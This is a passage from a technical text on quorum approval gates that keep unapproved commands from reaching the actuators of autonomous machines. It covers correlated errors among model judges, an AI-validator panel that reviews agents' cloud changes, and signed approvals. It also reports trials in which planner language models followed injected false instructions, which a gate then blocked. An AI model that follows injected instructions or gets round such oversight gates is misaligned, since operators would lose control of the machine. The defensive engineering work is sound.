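Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence supported or contradicted another. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some items were open to interpretation, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A question such as whether a person is standing in a lane should be less open to interpretation. However,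 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on forecasting questions, which have definite outcomes.

For two modules, correlation can be converted directly into a rate of dangerous acceptance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that both accept a false claim:

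both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both error rates are 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, the result is 0.00109, almost the same as the beta-factor result. Therefore, ρ has nearly the same effect as β for two modules that rarely err.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of these shared errors, and the rest occurred because each model was often wrong on its own.

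Using models from different families could still help a gate. With error rates of 1%, the same fall in correlation would reduce the rate of double mistakes from about 0.0037 to 0.0027, or by roughly a quarter. Very accurate models from different families may not show the same fall, because accurate models tend to share more errors.

Correlations between pairs of modules can also understate how often the whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that no available model can solve some problems. A designer should therefore count how often all the modules fail together as well as comparing them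 in pairs.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show how to calculate upper and lower limits on the accuracy of voting among object detectors. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. A voting rule can then get at most two of the three objects right and at least one. They calculate these limits over many images from a simulated vehicle, using different detection models or different cameras. The upper limit matters more for safety, because no voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed.

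Both methods need correct answers to compare with, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that does not. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "the lane is clear" and "the lane is blocked". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors does not prove independence.

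### A diverse quorum for cloud administration

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested whether a panel of different AI models approves fewer dangerous actions than one model or several copies of it. The actions were changes to cloud computing systems, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. All the scenarios were synthetic, and no physical machine was under the system's control. The design is otherwise very similar to a quorum gate:

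1. An AI agent proposes an exact change, lists the conditions that must remain true afterwards, and attaches the evidence it used.
2. The control system scores the possible harm and selects two, four or seven validators, with more for riskier changes. They must differ in model family and role, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and their past errors must not be too strongly correlated.
3. Each validator examines the proposal in isolation and signs a vote. It cannot make the change itself.
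4. The control system adds up the approvals, giving more weight to validators with better records. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk, and validators in critical roles can veto the change.
5. A separate gate checks the votes and signatures before it allows the change.

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates: 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to calibrate the system. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios among the remaining 400, each run five times.

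| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One validator | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse quorum | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse quorum's 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 runs. The same-model quorum did no better than the single validator, as the beta-factor model would predict for a β close to 1. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the single validator was the proposing agent reviewing its own work, while the same-model quorum used only a compact model, which may have been less capable than some members of the diverse panel.

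He and Yu also removed or changed parts of the design one at a time. They call these results preliminary.

| Version of the quorum | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| No confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No veto | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| One model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |

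Specialised roles mattered almost as much as using different models. This supports giving modules different things to check, as in the yard truck, instead of asking several models the same general question.

He and Yu also resampled the validators' votes to simulate different levels of error correlation. The diverse quorum approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0, 0.8% at 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. The figures for 0.5 and 0.75 may be too low, because the method derives group failures from pairwise correlations, an approach that underestimated group failures in Chen's data.

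The 8.4% figure also helps explain the main result. At a correlation of 1, the panel gains nothing from independent errors, yet its rate of unsafe approvals was still far below the same-model quorum's 21.0%. That difference probably came from more capable models and specialised roles. Independence would then account for the further fall from 8.4% to 0.3%.

The validators' prompts still differed only in the role and the description of the data each could read, and all the validators read the evidence that the proposing agent had collected. The control system reduced their dependence on that evidence by giving each validator its own view of the system's current state. Malicious text in a proposal could still mislead several validators at once, which He and Yu list as a remaining risk. The truck's route-and-authority checker is much less exposed to this risk because it does not interpret text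 from the scene.

The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators, 2.36 seconds with four and 4.12 seconds with seven. At 5 m/s, the truck would travel between 7 and 21 m during these delays. A similar panel could review a new job or the uncoupling of a trailer while the truck was parked. Steering needs independent approvals from separate sensors and simple programs that can respond within milliseconds.

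## Making a refusal binding at the actuator

Independent approvals are useful only if a refusal stops the command. Every path to the actuators must therefore pass through the gate, and no module may be relied on to enforce a refusal of its own commands. Kim and colleagues require robot guardrails to be "non-bypassable at execution time". Designers can easily overlook self-enforcement because a system that relies on it works normally until the module misbehaves.

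### A veto that the supervised program had to apply

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, made this mistake in the first version of a simulated drone system and measured the consequences. The simulation combined two drones and a ground vehicle with PX4, a real autopilot program. On each vehicle, a program called the worker turned tasks into movement commands. A separate safety board, also simulated, read only the vehicle's own sensors and vetoed every command while the vehicle was too close to an obstacle, tilted too far or low on battery.

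In the first version, the board sent its verdict to the worker, which was supposed to hold the drone's position after a veto. Borghoff and colleagues then replaced the worker with a tampered one that ignored vetoes and flew the drone at a building. They later added a gate, a separate program between the worker and the autopilot that forwards only commands the board has approved, and repeated the attack. They also tested both versions with an untampered worker that received a forged mission to fly towards a building.

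| Fault | Worker applies the veto | Separate gate applies the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Forged mission, honest worker | No collisions in 10 runs; closest approach 6.23 m | No collisions in 10 runs; closest approach 6.30 m |
| Tampered worker | 10 collisions in 10 runs, at 4.94 m/s | No collisions in 10 runs; stopped 5.88 m away |

An average of 18.1 unsafe commands per run reached the autopilot without the gate, and none did with it. The veto took effect within about 95 ms of the drone's lidar reporting the building closer than 10 m. Ten runs are few, but the gate clearly caused the difference, because the board and its rules were the same in both versions. Testing only the forged mission would have shown almost no difference between them.

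The drones needed the 10 m threshold because a vehicle keeps moving for some distance after a gate blocks its next command. A drone flying at 5 m/s stopped about 4 m past the threshold, so the board's default of 1.5 m would have been too short.

The simulated gate had two weaknesses. It ran on the same computer as the worker, so an attacker who controlled that computer could have changed both. It also could block position targets sent to the autopilot but could not cut power to the motors. The second weakness mattered in an early version, when a software error sent both drones to the same target and they collided outside the narrow view of their forward sensors. The board then detected the excessive tilt, but holding a position target cannot right a drone that has tipped over. Borghoff and colleagues concluded that the veto has to act at the actuators.

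### Closing the other paths

In the yard truck, the motor controller and steering servo should accept movement commands only from the gate, and the planner's computer should have no connection to their network. A remote-driving link, a diagnostic socket or a manual control panel could each bypass the gate. The designer has to route each one through the gate or make it work only after someone has physically switched off automatic driving. The collision checker can still apply the brakes directly, without going through the gate.

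A crash in the gate's own software could also let an unapproved command through. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a controller should not execute the planner's raw command just because the authorisation program has stopped. One way to prevent this is to allow movement only while the gate keeps repeating a signal. If the signal stops, the motor controller cuts drive power, so a crashed gate or a broken cable has the same effect on the motor as a refusal.

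Separate hardware gives stronger protection than a separate program. The Guarded Swarms design would use analogue circuits on each vehicle that react in microseconds, while the simulated board took about 100 to 190 ms to react to a nearby obstacle. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose moving threshold rules and human authorisation into programmable chips as well. They have not built a prototype, so the gate's cost and speed are unknown.

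### What an approval has to specify

A genuine approval can still cause harm if an attacker can use it for something else. In AuthGuard-R, the robot authorisation gate by Chepuri and Srivastava, approvers of high-risk actions sign a *digest*, a short fingerprint that a hash function H calculates from the details of the approval:

digest = H(mission identifier, action, state summary, expiry time, approval counter)

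The signed mission also names the robot. If an attacker changes any of these details, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. The next table applies the same idea to the yard truck.

| Detail in the approval | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact command | An approval to drive at 2 m/s releases a command to drive at 5 m/s |
| Machine | An approval for one truck moves another |
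| State | An approval given while the trailer's support legs are down still counts after someone has raised them |
| Expiry time | An approval given before a worker entered the lane still counts afterwards |
| Counter | An attacker reuses a genuine approval before it expires, and the truck repeats the movement |

Each detail also depends on something the gate has to get right:

- **Command.** The same command must always produce the same bytes, and two different commands must never produce the same bytes.
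- **Machine.** The gate should compare the approved identity with one in its own protected memory, because an attacker could change a name sent over the network.
- **State.** The truck moves half a metre between decisions, so an exact position is out of date almost immediately. For steering, a short expiry time is more practical. A state summary is more useful for slow, irreversible acts such as uncoupling.
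- **Counter.** The gate has to remember which approvals it has used, even after a restart. Restoring an old backup could make used approvals valid again.
- **Expiry time.** The gate needs a clock that an attacker cannot change.

Borghoff and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls the clock. When they held the safety board's clock at zero, the board could not determine whether its sensor data were fresh, so it vetoed every command and grounded the drone in all ten runs. In a separate test of the board alone, they froze the clock at a plausible time and stopped the sensors. The board never detected the missing data, although it did so after about 5 seconds when the clock was running. An approval checked against a frozen clock would likewise never expire. Borghoff and colleagues recommend an independent timer on the safety board itself.

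These details cannot make up for a badly written mission. In one early trial of AuthGuard-R, a robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission omitted that condition, so the gate accepted an unwanted return to base. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### Separate signatures or a threshold signature

A *digital signature* shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. In the simplest quorum, each approver signs the same digest separately and the gate counts the valid signatures.

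The gate has to check that each signature is valid and comes from a different signer, or one compromised module could vote twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested both requirements in a system for governing AI agents. When an attacker had one genuine key and forged the other signature, the system rejected the pair in all 1,000 trials. It also detected an attempt to count one key twice.

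A valid *threshold signature* shows that a quorum signed the message. Each of *n* participants holds a share of a secret key and uses it to make a partial signature. *Making Byzantine Consensus Live (Extended Version)* (2020) explains that anyone who collects enough partial signatures, a threshold of *t*, can combine them into one compact signature. The gate verifies it with a single public key. Fewer than *t* participants cannot produce a valid signature. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) adds that the partial signatures must all be for the same message, which is why the substation relays described earlier had to round their times before voting.

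| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Keys the gate stores | One for each approver | One |
| Signatures to verify | One for each approval | One |
| Identity of the approvers | Visible | Usually hidden |
| Can the gate require a particular approver? | Yes | No, any *t* key holders are enough |
| Setup | Each approver creates a key | Approvers need matching key shares and a joint signing procedure |

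Separate signatures suit the truck's driving decisions because both checkers have to approve. If the planner and the checkers shared a 2-of-3 threshold key, the planner and one checker could produce a valid signature without the other checker. Signatures may not be necessary inside the truck if each checker has its own wire to the gate and nothing else can transmit on that wire.

A threshold signature is a better choice when the approvers are interchangeable, as when any two of five yard supervisors can approve a command. AuthGuard-R can use one for its riskiest actions. A fixed program calculates a risk score from details such as the type of action, the place and the force involved. Moving along a public corridor might need one approval, entering a restricted area two, and disabling a safety interlock *t* of *n*. The planner cannot reduce the number of approvals required by describing the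 action differently.

An attacker who controls fewer than *t* key holders would have to create a new signature or reuse an old one, and Chepuri and Srivastava's security proof rules out both. Creating one would mean breaking the threshold scheme, which has only a negligible chance of success. An old one fails because its digest includes the action, state, expiry time and counter. A negligible chance is one that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the scheme's security setting as that setting increases.

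The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The threshold scheme is secure, and the approvers store their keys safely and separately.
- The gate, its clock and its record of used approvals are correct, and no attacker controls them.
- The robot's estimate of its own state is correct.
- The action that the approvers sign accurately describes what the robot will do.

Storing keys separately is easy to get wrong. If five supervisors keep their keys on one office server, an attacker who takes over that server gets all five.

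### Waiting for people to approve

Verifying *r* separate signatures takes about *r* times as long as verifying one, and a threshold signature removes most of the extra time. But when people have to approve a command, Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for approvals to take longer than any of the cryptography, though they did not measure the wait.

Asking more supervisors can shorten the wait. Suppose two approvals are needed and each supervisor answers within a minute with probability 0.8, independently. With two supervisors, the probability that both answer in time is 0.8², or 64%. With three, at least two answer in time 89.6% of the time, and with five, 99.3%. However, adding supervisors also gives an attacker more keys to try to steal.

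An approval can also arrive too late to be useful. In experiments by Borghoff and colleagues, drones needed authorisation from a supervisor, played by a script, before they could intercept an intruder. The mission went ahead in all 20 runs with an approval delay of 0, 5 or 10 seconds, but in none with a delay of 20 seconds, because the evidence of the intruder expired after about 18.5 seconds. An expiry time therefore also limits how long people have to think. It has to be long enough for them to answer, but not so long that they may approve an action for a situation that has changed.

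### What the AuthGuard-R trials tested

In the 240 attack trials described earlier, the planner followed the false instruction in 23 of 120 trials when it was Claude Haiku 4.5 and did so in 86 of 120 when it was Qwen2.5 7B. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions, so its performance did not depend on how easily an attacker could mislead the planner.

Chepuri and Srivastava also wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. A safety check alone accepted all 11 unauthorised actions, as the researchers had intended. The complete system rejected all 11 and accepted the seven legitimate actions.

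Threshold approval appeared in only one of these 18 handwritten cases, an attempt to bypass it, and in none of the 240 trials with language models. No trial used a real or simulated robot. The results support checking actions against a signed mission but provide almost no evidence about how threshold approval would work on a moving machine.

### Protecting the voter

When every command passes through one voter, that voter is a single point of failure. A voter stuck on "release" lets every dangerous command through, however good the modules are, and one stuck on "block" stops the machine from moving.

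A simple voter reduces this risk because engineers can test it thoroughly. If each of three modules can send an approval, a refusal or nothing, there are only 27 combinations to test, apart from differences in timing. The voter can still break, so a designer may want two of them. Let *a* be the chance that a voter is stuck on "release" and *b* the chance that it is stuck on "block". If the voters fail independently:

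| Arrangement | Dangerous commands get through | Safe commands cannot get through |
|---|---|---|
| One voter | *a* | *b* |
| Two voters, both must release | *a*² | 2*b* − *b*² |
| Two voters, either can release | 2*a* − *a*² | *b*² |

Drago and colleagues assumed that simple parts such as voters fail once in a million hours. Over 1,000 hours without repair, each voter would have about a 0.001 probability of failing. If half of these failures wrongly release a command and half wrongly block one, *a* and *b* are both 0.0005. Requiring both voters to release a command reduces the chance of a dangerous failure from 0.0005 to 0.00000025, but raises the chance of a blocked machine from 0.0005 to about 0.001.

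Two switches in series can interrupt power to the truck's drive motor. Each is controlled by a different voter, so either voter can cut the power. This arrangement works well for the drive motor but less well for steering, because the truck still has to steer while it comes to a stop.

Extra voters also add connections that can fail. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a 2-of-3 safety system that shut down a turbine after one of its three controllers failed. Such a system tolerates one failed controller only while its voting, synchronisation and communications work properly.

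### Voting at the actuator

In the Space Shuttle's control-surface actuators, four servo channels pushed on one mechanism, so three correct channels could overpower a faulty one without a separate electronic voter. NASA's *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* explains that this had to happen without delay because a false command that drove an actuator to its limit could destroy the vehicle in as little as 10 to 400 ms, depending on the phase of flight, which was too fast for the crew to react.

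NASA considered two other designs:

- **A standby system.** One system would send all the commands, and a device that detected dangerous loads would switch to another. NASA rejected this partly because the signs of danger varied during the mission.
- **Loosely linked systems.** Four systems would use their own sensor data, and the actuators would even out short-term differences. This depended on exact knowledge of how the vehicle behaved, and its design was still changing.

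NASA instead synchronised the four systems closely so that their commands would match. It needed at least three systems to identify a faulty one by comparison, and a fourth so that it could still do this after one had failed. It avoided relying on built-in self-tests because faults in the test circuits on earlier programmes had led to false conclusions about whether equipment worked.

The F/A-18A fighter used a similar method. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2002) describe four electronic channels whose forces combine in the coils of the motors that move the hydraulic valves. The design keeps working after two failures and then puts each surface into its own safe state. The trailing-edge flap returns to neutral, and the stabilator, the moving tail surface, switches to mechanical control.

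Combining forces removes the single voter, but it requires special actuators and several matching commands. It also cannot block a command, because the mechanism always follows the combined force. The truck's checkers vote yes or no, so they have no steering forces to combine. A designer could use both methods by having the checkers approve a steering angle that several servo channels then carry out together. Each channel would have to verify the approval itself, or one faulty part could send the same wrong angle to all of them.

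The Shuttle's four main computers ran the same programs, so an error in them could still have made all four channels push the wrong way at once. Minott, Peller and Cox report in *Space Shuttle Digital Flight Control System* that a fifth computer held a backup flight control system.

### Triton and the safety controllers that could have agreed

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to try to reprogram several safety controllers at once in a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant. The controllers were designed to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. Each ran the same program on three processors and voted on the results.

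According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers used the malware in June and again in August. They moved through the plant's networks to the safety system and installed the malware there. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the malware changed the controllers' built-in software in memory.

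The attack failed because of a mistake in the malware. A statement from the incident investigators, printed in Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast*, says the controllers shut the plant down safely when a check comparing the program code on their redundant processors failed. The FBI attributes the fault to bugs in the malware. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the attack caused two emergency shutdowns. The indictment it describes alleges that the attackers, including an employee of a Russian defence research institute, wanted the safety system to fail while appearing to work normally.

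*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main support provider for the plant's safety system did not at first recognise the failures as an attack. The plant called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

The processors' comparison detected a difference between copies of the program, but it could not show whether anyone had approved them. If the attackers had loaded the same working, altered program onto all three processors, the copies would have matched and the processors would have voted unanimously for the wrong result.

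An altered quorum gate could be more dangerous than an altered shutdown system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes a US assessment that a weakened safety system does not by itself make a properly working plant malfunction, because it does not control the process. A quorum gate, however, is the last component before the actuators, so if it can create commands as well as block them, an attacker who changes its program can move the machine directly.

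### Approving updates to the gate

Manufacturers leave part of this problem to the operator. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature Validation in Logix SIS*, the manual for a current safety controller, says that the program signatures on its two redundant controllers must match. Updating the controllers' built-in software while the system is running makes the signatures differ, and the user must validate the new safety program on the second controller before switching control to it.

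The official advice after Triton was to control when anyone can change a safety controller's program. Many of these controllers have a physical key switch that selects the operating mode. Jeffries and colleagues advise using program mode only for legitimate changes. They say poor security practices allowed the attackers to reprogram the controllers. The FBI recommends an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, written procedures for changing the key position, and regular checks of who has the keys.

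These measures limit only when the truck's gate can be changed, so a quorum should also have to approve each update. At least two authorised people should test the new program and sign its digest, together with the truck's identity and a version number that prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old program with known flaws. Approval could take hours because the truck would be parked. A threshold signature would work well because the approvers are interchangeable and the truck would need to store only one public key.

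The processors would then compare their programs with the approved digest as well as with one another. They should repeat this check while running, because Triton changed software in memory and a start-up check could miss such a change. A separate chip should do the checking and be able to cut drive power itself, since an altered program could report that it had passed its own test.

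## Keeping the machine working when approvals are missing

A binding refusal leaves the machine without a new command. So far, the yard truck has made a controlled stop whenever a command was not approved. At ten decisions a second, even good modules would trigger that stop far too often, and in some places stopping is dangerous.

### How often the gate would refuse

The truck makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each module independently refuses 1% of safe commands, a 2-of-2 gate blocks about 716 safe commands an hour and a 2-of-3 gate blocks about 11. The truck's two checkers work as a 2-of-2 gate, because neither can be outvoted and the planner always approves its own proposal. The truck would therefore begin stopping needlessly about every five seconds.

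One remedy is to stop the truck only after three blocks in a row. If blocks were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.0199³, or about 0.000008. The truck would then stop needlessly about once every three and a half hours, which would seem to disrupt its work very little.

However, the scene hardly changes in a tenth of a second. If the collision checker mistakes a plastic sheet for a solid object, it will probably make the same mistake at the next decision. Suppose the gate still blocks 716 commands an hour, but each block has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The blocks then come in about 72 runs an hour, each lasting a second on average, and 81% of them reach three blocks. The truck stops 58 times an hour, about 200 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. A designer therefore needs to know how long refusals last as well as how many there are.

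### What to do after a refusal

| Response | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last approved command | A vote is late or a module has a brief glitch | The scene has changed since the approval |
| Slow down | Refusals continue, but no module has detected an immediate danger | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Run a prepared fallback manoeuvre | The last approval has expired | The manoeuvre may not suit the place |
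| Hand over to a person | The machine is in a stable state and the problem needs judgement | The person may be busy or out of contact |

A gate can use these responses in order. If the modules approve half a second of driving at a time, the truck can follow the rest of the approved path while it waits for a new approval, but only until the current approval expires. It should not freeze its steering angle, because that would keep it turning at the end of a bend.

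The truck travels 1 m while it waits the 0.2 seconds between the first block and the third. With braking at 2.5 m/s², this increases its total stopping distance from 5 m to 6 m. If the truck brakes gently at 1 m/s² during the wait, the total is 5.6 m. A single false refusal then slows the truck by only 0.1 m/s, and it soon regains that speed.

The right response also depends on why the command was refused. A short hold is justified when a vote is late, but not when the collision checker detects a person, so the checker keeps its direct connection to the brakes.

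Handing over to a remote person is the slowest response. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports a median one-way delay between its cars and remote staff of about 150 ms for American centres and 250 ms for centres abroad. With a delay of 250 ms each way, a truck moving at 5 m/s would travel 2.5 m during the round trip, and further while the person works out what is happening. Remote staff therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision, though they can help once the truck has slowed or stopped.

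Remote advice can also be wrong. Waymo's software can reject it, and all seven companies that answered a US Senate inquiry said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But Senator Markey's office reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim. The gate should count a remote person's answer as one more vote, and the collision checker should still be able to block the movement.

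### Where stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine when approvals are missing can be dangerous. A vehicle that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing can be hit by a train. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and one that hovers runs down its battery. A crane that abruptly stops moving sideways leaves its load swinging. On a 10 m cable, a load travelling at 1 m/s would swing out by about 1 m.

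Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition should include a minimum standard. He says a car that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as less automated than one that reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

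For a level crossing, the designer can have the modules make the decision before the truck enters. Suppose the truck and trailer are 15 m long and the crossing is 10 m wide. At 5 m/s they need five seconds to clear it, which is 50 decisions by the approval gate. With a 2-of-2 gate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false refusal during the crossing is 63%. The gate should therefore let the truck enter only after the modules have approved the whole path to the far side, with enough room there for the trailer. If an approval is missing once the truck is on the rails, the fallback is to finish crossing.

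This also limits the rule that one module can order a stop while several must approve movement. The rule makes sense in the yard because a needless stop usually wastes a few seconds, while a wrong movement can kill someone. On the crossing, a needless stop can be just as deadly. Either checker should be able to keep the truck from entering the crossing, but one refusal should not stop it on the rails. If a person is in the way, the collision checker should still brake, because hitting the person is more certain than a train arriving.

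### Using physical stability to absorb missed cycles

Some machines can miss a command without harm because their motion changes little in a few milliseconds. *Consensual Resilient Control* (Matovic, Graczyk and colleagues, 2023) uses this to reduce the number of replicas needed to tolerate *f* faulty ones from the usual 2*f* + 1 to *f* + 1. With *f* + 1 replicas, the system can detect a disagreement but not settle it immediately.

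Matović (2024), in *Cybersecurity of Critical Information Infrastructure and Control*, a doctoral thesis, explains the mechanism in detail. With two replicas and one fault, it works like this:

1. Both replicas receive the same sensor readings and the same saved state. Each proposes a command and an update to the state.
2. If the proposals match exactly, the voter sends the command and saves the update.
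3. If they differ, the voter does neither. It can hold the previous command if the machine needs one.
4. The system resets both replicas after every cycle, even if nothing seems wrong, in case an attacker has compromised one without being noticed.
5. After a disagreement, both replicas repeat the calculation with the old readings. The voter has kept the earlier proposals, so it can match a correct one from each cycle even if a different replica fails this time.

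Every cycle produces at least *n* − *f* correct proposals from *n* replicas, and the voter needs *f* + 1 that match. The number of cycles it may need is therefore:

*k* = (*f* + 1) ÷ (*n* − *f*), rounded up

To tolerate one fault, two replicas may need two cycles, while three replicas need only one. To tolerate two faults, three replicas may need three cycles, four may need two, and five need one.

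Resetting the replicas so often is practical only because each reset is quick. Values that must survive a reset, such as the controller's accumulated error, are kept in shared memory that replicas can read but only the voter can change. In the tests, a replica took 0.39 microseconds to propose an update to these values, while starting a new process took an average of 329 microseconds.

Matović tested the design on a home-made inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart has to keep upright. Two replicas ran on a Raspberry Pi with ordinary Linux, and the test software injected faults. In one recorded sequence with 7 ms cycles, the motor was receiving power 66% of the time. A fault then made the replicas disagree, and the voter held that setting. In the next cycle, the software injected another fault, but the voter matched a new proposal with one from the previous cycle and reduced the setting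 to 8.3%.

The held command was far from the one the controller computed, so the method relies heavily on the machine's ability to tolerate the difference. The pendulum test shows that the mechanism can work, but most of the measurements are of processing time and give little evidence of how long the rod would stay up under repeated faults.

According to Matović, some electric steering systems can miss up to 17 deadlines. That number cannot be applied directly to the yard truck, because the truck travels 8.5 m in the 1.7 seconds that 17 of its gate decisions take.

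The design also depends on several assumptions:

- The voter, operating system and clock are trustworthy.
- The replicas differ enough that one attack does not work on all of them.
- An attacker needs longer than *k* cycles to take over a replica again after a reset. In the pendulum test this was only 14 ms, which an automated attack might beat. One compromised replica could then supply both matching votes.

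Two steering replicas in the truck could combine votes from different cycles while the truck followed its approved path for one more decision. The collision checker should not combine votes this way, because a worker may have stepped out between cycles.

### Agreeing on measurements first, or recovering afterwards

Replicas can also disagree because the network lost different messages to each of them. *Quarts* (Saab, Mohiuddin and colleagues) reduces the number of missed cycles by making replicas agree on their measurements before they calculate a command. The replicas first request missing data from one another, then vote on which set of measurements to use. Those that have the chosen set calculate identical commands. If the vote fails, the replicas skip the cycle, so Quarts suits only controllers that can continue correctly after skipped cycles.

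Both steps together take at most five times the longest network delay, or 2.5 ms in Saab and colleagues' simulated power grid. The grid needed a command every 20 ms, or 180,000 an hour. With two replicas, Quarts missed about 16 commands an hour, while three existing methods missed between 178 and 223. Adding a third replica increased the mean time between faults from 5 minutes to 4.5 days. The simulation assumed that replicas fail independently, so a shared fault could make the real improvement much smaller.

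Quarts handles replicas that crash or respond late, but not compromised ones. With two replicas, it can let one act alone if that replica has all the measurements and an up-to-date state. This is useful when the other replica has crashed, but it would let a single compromised replica control the machine. Consensual Resilient Control would instead wait for a match.

Cai and Phan's GeoShield corrects faults after they take effect. Replicas within a region send one another their signed results. If two results differ, a replica that notices sends the evidence to the other computers, which repeat the calculation to find the wrong one. They exclude the faulty computer and switch to a work schedule prepared for its loss. Recovery requires 2*f* + 1 computers in the region, although each task runs on only *f* + 1 of them.

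An attacker who takes over several computers in turn can extend the disruption. With a recovery limit of 500 ms and three compromised computers, the disruption could last 1.5 seconds. The truck could travel 7.5 m in that time, which would be unacceptable near people.

Attackers can also abuse the fallback. A GeoShield region switches to a safe mode with reduced functions if expected messages from another region do not arrive in time, so a compromised computer could force the switch by delaying messages. GeoShield limits how many messages each computer can delay or drop, and temporarily bars any computer that reaches the limit from communication between regions. The truck's gate could keep a similar record of late votes and send the truck for inspection when one checker is late too often, because the truck should not ignore that checker and keep driving.

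### Why the threshold should not fall with the number of modules

Losing a module makes false refusals much more common. If the truck had three collision checkers and needed approval from two, the checkers would wrongly block about 11 commands an hour. If one checker failed, both of the others would have to approve, and the figure would rise to 716. An operator who needed to keep the trucks moving would then have a strong reason to accept one approval instead of two.

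Lowering the threshold when modules go silent is dangerous because the silent modules may be the sound ones. Suppose a 3-of-5 gate must tolerate two compromised modules, and the attacker silences two sound modules by flooding their network connections, leaving two compromised modules and one sound one. If the threshold stays at three, a dangerous command passes only when the sound module approves it by mistake, which has a probability of 0.01. If the gate instead requires a majority of the modules that still answer, the threshold falls to two and the attacker can approve any command. The lone surviving channel discussed earlier is an extreme case of the same problem.

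A lower threshold can be justified if the gate has proof that the excluded module was faulty. If at most two of the five modules can be faulty and the gate excludes a faulty one, at most one of the remaining four is faulty, so a 2-of-4 threshold still guarantees at least one approval from a working module. GeoShield's repeated calculation can provide such proof, but a timeout cannot. Quarts keeps silent replicas in its count and accepts a result early only if their votes could not change it.

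Consensual Resilient Control lets a trusted manager program change which replicas' votes count and how many faults the voter tolerates. This helps with repairs, because a new replica can start making proposals before its votes count. But anyone who controls the manager also controls the threshold. A quorum should therefore approve these changes, just as it approves updates to the gate.

When the truck loses a checker, slowing down is safer than lowering the approval threshold. At 2 m/s, the truck can brake to a stop in 0.8 m. Even if it waits a second for approval before braking, it stops within 2.8 m, compared with 5 m for an immediate stop from 5 m/s.

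### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They then wait for an answer, so a late reply delays them just as a late approval would delay a machine with a quorum gate.

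The company's first account, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed some answers. Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a more detailed account:

- From noon, some traffic lights were dark, but the cars had no notable problems during the first few hours.
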